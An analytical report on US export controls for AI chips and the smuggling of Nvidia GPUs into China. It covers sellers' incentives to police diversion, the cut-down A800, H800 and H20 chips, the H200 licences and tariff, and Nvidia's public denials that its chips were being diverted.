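# AI chip sellers and the policing of smuggling: what Nvidia and the server makers did, and what a global ban would change

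## How AI chips are sold and what their sellers stand to gain or lose

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the ones that developers most want. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused applications by default. Hundreds of thousands of these chips have probably reached Chinese buyers anyway, through front companies, brokers and data centres in third countries. Moving a controlled product to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid is usually called diversion, and it often follows a sale that looked lawful.

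The government cannot follow every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these export controls, had about $55m a year for enforcement in the mid-2020s. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares that budget with smugglers' earnings, which it estimates were probably about $140m from three reported cases alone. BIS therefore relies on the companies that sell the chips, and calls industry a "front line of defense". How well this works depends on what the sellers can find out about smuggling and what they lose by looking for it.

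### From the factory to the user

Nvidia designs the H100, the chip researchers now use as a unit for counting other AI chips, and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make it. Nvidia then sells the chip at a large margin, usually to a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or HPE, which builds several chips into a complete computer and adds a much thinner margin. Big customers buy directly from the server maker, while smaller ones go through a distributor, who takes a cut for finding them and handling the order. The buyer is often a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The person who finally uses the chip may be a programmer in another country who pays by the hour and never learns where the chip is.

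When AI chips are smuggled into China, the brokers collect the markup. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts black-market prices at up to twice the maker's. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest public count of smuggled chips, lists one alleged deal in which about 2,000 chips cost roughly $50m from the maker and sold for $103m in China. Nvidia and the server maker receive the same amount whether the machine stays in Kuala Lumpur or goes on to Shenzhen.

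Each company in the supply chain sees only part of a chip's route. Nvidia sees its own orders, service requests, and the sites of some very large installations. A broker who called himself William told reporters that his $120m order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nonetheless counts those chips among the ones that reached China. Such an inspection establishes only where the servers are that day, and they can be moved afterward.

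The server maker knows the delivery address and often sends engineers to install the machines, which is presumably why BIS treats a customer who declines installation as a warning sign. A distributor may know little beyond the buyer's paperwork. Only the neocloud knows who logs in, and because it owns the hardware, it is also best placed to send it elsewhere. CNAS based its estimate on two routes that exploit these gaps in knowledge. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order in bulk from server makers or Nvidia itself, and forward part of what they receive.

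Even a chip manufacturer can be wrong about who its customer is. According to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the Chinese company Huawei used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC.

### What the law forbids, and what a seller has to know

Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip counts as advanced, roughly, if its total processing performance (TPP) is above a set limit. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in those places, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS enforced this second requirement unevenly after May 2025, when the Trump administration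 dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era regulation. According to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, companies such as Alibaba could then buy servers with Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in places like Singapore and Malaysia. BIS (2026) restated the requirement on 31 May.

The rules tightened again on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion, unless the buyer's parent company is American. The rule also restricts renting. Chinese companies had long rented chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI described in April as generally lawful. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies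 Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the control also covers later transfers and changes of use, whoever holds the chip by then. The firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of older arrangements contestable.

Since January 2026, BIS has considered, case by case, licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the newest, so Nvidia has a legal market there to protect.

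Much of a seller's legal exposure depends on what it "knows". In the export regulations, BIS defines knowledge to include positive knowledge of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them. Lawyers writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement describe high probability as an equal alternative to actual knowledge. Awareness of a high probability is enough for a civil penalty, but for a criminal conviction prosecutors must prove willfulness, which is harder.

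Sellers have only a limited duty to investigate their customers. BIS tells exporters that they may rely on what a customer tells them, without checking it, unless there are "red flags". These include a buyer with little business background, a freight forwarder as the final destination, and a product that does not fit the buyer's trade (the agency's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers). Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if the answers do not explain it, must either refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS. The agency also warns, "Do not self-blind." A firm may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty worse. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

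On the face of this guidance, a company that never sets up a system for tracing its chips has not blinded itself, because it has cut off no information that would have reached it in the normal course of business. A company that does set one up will find red flags, each of which creates a duty. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, criticised the May guidance in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) for placing no due-diligence duties on chip producers. The November rule partly addresses this criticism. Exporters, foundries and data centres must now perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including those customers' direct and indirect owners.

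### How many chips are diverted

The first widely used estimate came from CNAS in June 2025. Its researchers extrapolated from press reports and 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, and ran many simulations with varying inputs. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI published the best current estimate of AI chips smuggled into China in April 2026. It put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It equals about 466,000 physical chips, since a newer chip counts for more than one H100. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

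Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for allegations that may be wrong or chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. That gave roughly 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might move in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. That gave roughly 700,000.

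The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both rest partly on the same newspaper reports, and the market-side method follows CNAS's. The detection rate is a guess, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up most of the export-side estimate. Supermicro servers account for about 141,000 of the 282,000, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed for another 111,000. Nobody has proved either allegation in court, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

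In September 2026 researchers at Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* programme compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6bn of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3bn of smuggled chips on that route alone. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented only 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4m, along with 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought. It counted only chips named in the records it had, and believes its findings almost certainly understate the flow.

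The alleged cases imply a price of $25,000 to $34,000 a chip. At that price, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have brought in $12bn to $16bn over two years, shared among Nvidia, the server makers and their suppliers. Nobody has shown that these companies knew where the chips were going, though the sum is large enough to matter to them.

### When policing pays

A seller that cares only about money will police its customers if

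*drop in the chance of punishment × cost of punishment > profit on diverted units + profit on legal sales lost through checks + cost of checking.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller earns $1bn from units that end up diverted. Strict checks would cost it that $1bn, another $2bn in profit from lawful customers who dislike the delay or intrusion and buy elsewhere, and $0.1bn to run, for a total of $3.1bn. If checking lowers the chance of punishment by ten percentage points, say from 15% to 5%, it pays only if punishment would cost the seller more than $31bn, since a tenth of $31bn is $3.1bn.

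Actual penalties are far smaller. Fortune journalist Amanda Gerut reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) that BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252m in February 2026 for shipping $126m of goods to China without permission. Fines and forfeitures across all cases of semiconductor technology smuggled to China came to nearly $420m in twelve months. CNAS cites a Reuters report that TSMC might face a penalty of $1bn or more over the Huawei chips. An export ban would cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars, but the threat is hard to believe because the government is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" (BIS, 2026).

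The ten-point drop may also be too large. If only about a quarter of diversion is detected, the seller's chance of punishment before any checks is probably below 25%, because investigators who uncover a scheme still have to show that the seller knew. Checks could even raise that chance, since a company that collects evidence of diversion and ships anyway has created proof that it knew. The November rule, however, makes it riskier not to check, because a seller that skips the required diligence is now in breach whether or not it knew of any diversion.

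When chips are scarce, the profit on diverted units gives a seller little reason to look away. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can refuse a suspicious buyer in Singapore and sell the unit to the next customer at about the same price. BIS treats scarcity as a current problem and requires exporters that want to sell H200s to China to certify that enough remain available to American buyers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that the January policy could allow up to a million chips into China, and examines whether producing them would displace American orders. If the profit on diverted units is zero, the invented seller's total falls from $3.1bn to $2.1bn, and the punishment needed falls from $31bn to $21bn. Nearly all of the remaining $2.1bn comes from the legal market.

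Losing lawful customers can hurt a chip company even when chips are scarce, but the damage is slow. Within a single quarter, a lawful customer who walks away from an intrusive check seems as easy to replace as a smuggler, because other buyers are queuing. But customers who come to distrust the company's products may design their next data centre around a competitor's chips, and they will still be using them when the shortage ends. A government may also close a whole country to the company's products. The legal market therefore means everything a company may lawfully sell and would lose over years under stricter rules or damaged trust. It is also the term that an international ban on advanced AI would change most.

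Smuggling can damage the legal market. The five-country licence requirement is in effect a penalty for smuggling, and it applies to every seller, careful or not. Nvidia supplies most of the chips and bears most of the cost, so it has some reason to prevent smuggling. A server maker with a small share has less reason, because its own checks would do little to keep the Malaysian market open while its rivals went on selling there.

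### Salespeople and resellers

When chips are scarce, Nvidia gains nothing from diversion because it can sell the same chips to another customer at the same price. But a reseller profits from the difference between prices inside and outside China. In the deal for 2,000 chips, the customer inside China pays $103m, while a customer outside China would pay about the ordinary price of $50m. A shortage tends to widen that $53m gap. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors the grey market in semiconductors, told Gerut.

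Sales staff are commonly paid by the deal, so a salesperson loses income when an order is refused, even if the company sells the same machines to someone else a week later. The company bears the legal risk of whatever the salesperson knew. A company with no interest in diverting chips can therefore still ship many that are diverted, if its sales staff gain from the orders and don't tell the compliance department what they hear from customers.

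Some compliance departments do stop suspicious sales. Prosecutors allege that in October 2023 three US-based partners ordered 750 servers for $170m for a sham buyer in Thailand, and that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. If servers were short at the time, turning down the $170m may have cost the seller very little. The employee who had hoped to book the sale would have felt the loss more, but employees also face a greater legal risk because they can go to prison. When prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over $2.5bn of Supermicro servers, they charged a co-founder but not the company.

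## Nvidia's chips built to fit under the export limits

Nvidia had a large lawful business in China when the United States began restricting AI chips. In late 2023 it told investors that China and the other countries under the rules had been bringing in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia kept a good part of that business by designing chips that fell just short of BIS's export limits. Buyers could get these chips legally, without diversion or smuggling. The effort Nvidia put into them indicates how much a legal market is worth to a seller. In 2025 the US government began claiming a share of the sales.

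### Slower links: the A800 and H800

In August 2022 officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to sell its A100 and newer H100 chips to China. BIS made the restriction general that October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over their links to other chips. The A100 barely met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s.

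The links matter because no single chip can train a large AI model. Developers split the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results many times a second. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle waiting for data. BIS presumably reasoned that a fast chip with slow links would be of limited use for the largest models.

The rules restricted a chip only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to lower only one number. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 GB/s, left the processor unchanged, and was selling the new chip in China as the A800 by November 2022. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, cutting its link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 to make the H800. The H800's TPP was still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to go faster.

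The slower links held Chinese developers back less than BIS had probably hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, which matched leading American models on many benchmarks, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers worked around the slower links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips. This took skill and used some computing power that would otherwise have gone into training.

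### Density, and the H20

BIS rewrote the limits in a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). It dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review noted, and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to require a licence. Both the A800 and the H800 therefore needed a licence. BIS also added a measure called performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the agency wanted to stop companies from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

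Suppose a company takes a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres and cuts the design into three equal chips. Each has a third of the TPP (1,600) and a third of the area, so the density is still 4,800 ÷ 800 = 6.0. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92, so the smaller chips would still need one.

Below this top tier, BIS created a lower one, for which a seller had to notify the agency before shipping to China. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, a chip fell into the lower tier if its TPP was between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density was at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 3.2. An administration official told reporters that the new limits set a "bright line". Such a line is easy to enforce, but chip designers can also see exactly where they have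 to stop.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below the limits in both lower-tier tests. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, a little over 1% below the limit of 2,400. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, about 9% below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore ship the H20 to China without a licence or a notice. It similarly replaced the RTX 4090 gaming card in China with a version whose TPP was just under 4,800.

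By TPP the H20 has only 15% of the power of an H100. But the 2023 rule set no limit on memory or links, and there Nvidia gave nothing up: the H20's links are as fast as the H100's and its memory is faster. Memory speed counts for a great deal when a company is running a finished model for its users, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that an H20 could be more than 20% faster than an H100 at running large language models. The approximate figures for the six chips are:

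| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

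AMD and Intel, Nvidia's main American competitors, took the same approach on a smaller scale. Intel sold a Chinese version of its Gaudi 2 chip with 21 network ports instead of 24. AMD designed a cut-down chip for China, but Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that Commerce officials had found it still too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD then brought out a weaker one, the MI308.

### Raimondo's warning

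In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told chip companies at a defence conference in California that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

A new chip takes months of engineering and large advance orders to the factory, so companies that believed Raimondo's threat of a next-day ban would have had no reason to design one just below the export limits. But she softened her position within two weeks. She told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell most kinds of AI chip to China, since most were for commercial use, and that the government would block only the most powerful ones, which Chinese companies could use to train frontier models. The H20 fitted her description of an acceptable chip fairly well. Commerce did not restrict it while she was in office, and Nvidia's revenue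 from China rose to $17.1bn in the year to January 2025.

BIS also relied on industry to help set the limits. In explaining the 2023 rule, it wrote that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include company engineers, to revise the chip thresholds. It had little choice, because it needed people who understood the chips. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for longer notice of new controls, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Chinese buyers later had sixteen months to buy the H20.

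### The H20 ban and the 15% share

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with similar memory speed or link speed. The 2023 rule had not limited either feature. Nvidia took a $4.5bn charge for H20s it could no longer sell and parts it had already ordered. It had sold $4.6bn of H20s earlier in the same quarter, and it expected to lose about $8bn of sales in the next. AMD warned of charges of up to $800m on the MI308.

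Nvidia's write-down was about 18 times the later Applied Materials fine, so the government can clearly hurt a chip seller financially. But the loss was not a penalty for smuggling, and Nvidia would have lost the same amount if it had traced every chip it sold. A threat like this gives a seller reason to lobby. It would give a seller reason to police its customers only if officials tied access to China to the seller's record on diversion, which they did not do.

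Nvidia lobbied, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, met President Trump in July 2025. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal on television, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

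In August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China in return for export licences. Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. The arrangement had legal problems, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet written the 15% into any regulation.

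Nvidia ended up with almost no H20 revenue to share. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50m of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, and a 15% share of that would be $7.5m.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025, Trump announced a larger concession, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In a social media post quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), he wrote that 25% would go to the United States. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. In five months, the administration went from offering China Nvidia's fourth-best chip to offering one just behind Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation.

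In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The rule's examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. BIS chose these limits to cover chips already on the market, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit under the government's limits.

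Besides putting American orders first, a company must certify that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. These checks would catch a mislabelled chip and might deter a careless buyer, but they don't include any later visit to see whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

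The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from anywhere else, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, have them tested there, and then ship them to China. When the chips enter the United States, Nvidia pays a 25% tariff, which the government introduced in parallel for chips with the same performance limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This route avoids the constitutional problem with the 15% deal because the government is now taxing an import.

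A week after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2, despite White House opposition, for a bill that would require licences for chips like these by law.

### The argument over selling

Nvidia's first defence of all these chips is that they were lawful, because BIS published numerical limits and Nvidia obeyed them. This argument is stronger than Nvidia's critics tend to admit. If officials wanted slower chips in China, they could have set lower limits. A vaguer rule, such as one against chips that are "too useful", would be harder for honest companies to follow and easier for dishonest ones to dispute. But Nvidia could have had little doubt about what the limits were for. BIS explained its 2023 changes by saying that chips below the old thresholds were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

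The second defence is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Programmers who learn to write for Nvidia's chips tend to stay with them, whereas a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, whose sales there fund its next generation of chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS had come to a similar view by January, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs it, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

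The fullest reply comes from David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former technology official on Trump's National Security Council. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), Feith argued that market share in China is the wrong measure, because American companies also sell cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese companies with better chips will build and export rivals to all of these. He also doubts that bans create competitors. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and Huawei is falling further behind in AI chips, where the controls are strict. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

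If Huawei's output is as low as those figures, Chinese developers will keep wanting American chips for years whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell them, so keeping them dependent is a weak argument for selling more.

Beijing held back purchases of the H20 and then of the H200, apparently to make Chinese companies buy from Chinese suppliers, so officials there seem to agree with Huang that American chips would slow Huawei down. Because they can block purchases, the United States can't make China dependent on American chips just by offering to sell them. Feith suggests other possible explanations: some in Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, or Chinese companies may already be getting better chips "through smuggling, remote access, and overseas purchases". If smuggled chips were competing with Nvidia's licensed ones, Nvidia had a commercial reason to stop the smuggling, though a weak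 one, since it had been paid for both.

### What the licensed sales came to

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a rarely invoked power to publish licence records that BIS normally keeps secret. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figure covers December 2025 to May 2026.

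The total of more than 879,000 chips counts approvals, not deliveries. The tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The total includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and it covers all Chinese buyers, not only those with military links.

The committee highlighted four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, a total of 272,000, or 31% of all the chips approved. The four are mainly consumer businesses, and the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Even so, that is a lot of chips to license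 to companies that another department links to an adversary's armed forces.

Nvidia's applications also mentioned two smaller companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called suspected "smuggling fronts". New York Times reporters had visited the companies' addresses and found empty offices and receptionists who had not heard of them. The companies' executives often had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Mast seemed unsure whether BIS had approved sales to Maginfra and New Matrix.

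Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Because the rating never varied, officials couldn't use it to decide which buyers to check. A seller that wants the licence and has no duty to inspect the buyer's office would be expected to give that rating. Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that BIS had attached strict conditions and limited the volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

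Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that none had been sold by late February, and Feith told the Senate that China had received none as of April. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia had shipped its first H200s there by late August but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia sold $2.4bn of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

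Nobody has published the number of chips behind the $2.4bn. At the $25,000 to $34,000 a chip that the alleged smuggling cases imply, it would be roughly 70,000 to 96,000, about a tenth of what BIS had approved. Reuters also reported that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. That is about as many as BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell by May, and at the same prices they would be worth $15bn to $20bn, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the number is too high.

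Licensed H200s brought in about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8bn revenue for the quarter. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of revenue, or $11bn, so most of Nvidia's legal sales there were of other products.

### What the government stands to lose

The government could have collected roughly $600m, or 25% of $2.4bn, on the chips that Nvidia sold that quarter. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 approved chips at the prices above, the tariff would have raised roughly $5.5bn to $7.5bn, at least a hundred times BIS's yearly enforcement budget.

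Taking a share of chip sales can give a government more reason to catch smugglers. Smugglers don't pay the 25% tariff, so the government loses around $6,000 to $8,500 each time a Chinese company buys a chip on the black market instead of under licence. This incentive is weaker when smugglers offer Blackwells, which no licence covers, because a buyer who can't get a smuggled Blackwell may not buy a licensed H200 instead, particularly if Beijing disapproves.

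The same share makes it expensive to act against a licensed buyer. If BIS learned that a company approved for 75,000 chips had been passing some of them to a military institute, revoking the licence would cost the government about $470m to $640m in tariffs. A president who had announced the sales as a good deal for taxpayers would also have to admit that one of the customers was diverting chips. Officials therefore have a reason not to look closely at the offices of a company like Maginfra. The seller also has less reason to believe a threat to close the Chinese market over diversion, because closing it would cost the government money.

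The money alone probably had little influence. Even $7.5bn is about a thousandth of annual federal spending, and the tariff goes to the Treasury, not BIS. The political commitment was likely a stronger influence, since the H200 sales followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that some senators claim Huang's public denials of smuggling also influenced the licences, and that one Republican has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about a suspect customer.

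The November 2026 rule on renting is at least consistent with a financial motive. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule and written its text. Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia were getting better hardware than the H200 without paying the 25% tariff, so the government gave up no tariff revenue by restricting them.

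## Nvidia's public denials that its chips were being smuggled

While Nvidia was asking the US government for permission to sell China the H20 and then the H200, it was telling reporters that smugglers were not moving its better chips there. Between May 2025 and June 2026 the company made three claims. Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. Company spokespeople said, more narrowly, that Nvidia itself had found none. They also argued that smuggled systems were hardly worth having because nobody would service them. News reports often treated these claims as one, but each needs different evidence to test it.

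### Lobsters and two-ton racks

The public argument began on 30 April 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published a post supporting the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most countries from 15 May. Anthropic asked for tighter limits and more money for enforcement, and gave examples of smuggling, including chips hidden in false pregnancy bellies and packed with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way.

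Customs officers had reported both kinds of case, though the goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards. Nvidia was probably right that nobody had carried a data-centre server over the border hidden under their clothes. But it was responding to the two most colourful examples, and most of the alleged trade went by ordinary freight with false paperwork.

Huang made a much broader claim on 17 May in Taipei, just before the Computex trade fair. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg, as Droulers (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons and so could not be carried in a backpack. He also said that Nvidia's customers "monitor themselves very carefully" because they want to go on buying. In the same interview, he welcomed Trump's decision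 a few days earlier to scrap the diffusion rule.

Neither reason is very convincing. A two-ton machine is easy to put in a shipping container, and most of the chips in the alleged cases were in smaller servers that a couple of people can move with a trolley. The point about customers is better, since a cloud company that hopes to buy from Nvidia for ten years has a lot to lose if Nvidia catches it smuggling. But a shell company set up to place one order has no future orders to lose, and a reseller who can make $53m on a single deal may not care much about the next one.

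A good deal of evidence was already public when Huang spoke. The New York Times had reported the $103m sale of about 2,000 chips nine months earlier, in August 2024. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later listed more evidence in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's imports of GPUs had risen by more than 3,000% in a year, though companies were also building many data centres there. The senators also cited Chinese engineers who arrived in Malaysia with hard drives, which is weaker evidence, because engineers who take their data to chips abroad don't need to smuggle the chips. None of this proved that any particular chip had reached China, but Huang's claim that there was no evidence at all was false when he made it.

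### "Farfetched"

The Financial Times reported on 24 July 2025 that at least $1bn of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls that spring. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", technically and economically, because the company serviced only authorised products. This reply neither confirmed nor denied the newspaper's report.

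Huang returned to a flat denial on 20 November 2025, when he said in a Bloomberg interview that there was no diversion, according to a letter from Warren to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had arrested US citizens and Chinese nationals over exports of Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. On 8 December it announced another case, involving $160m of H100s and H200s that smugglers had exported or tried to export. That day, Trump also announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

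Two days later The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to its sources, smugglers set up data centres in countries that could lawfully buy the chips, waited until inspectors had left, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China for reassembly. Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of such "phantom datacenters". It added that such smuggling "seems farfetched", but that it pursued every tip.

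This statement was more careful than Huang's, and it may well have been true. But the scheme was more plausible than Nvidia made it sound, because the broker who called himself William had already described a deal in which a visit from Nvidia's staff was one of the steps. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, but did not explain how the government knew.

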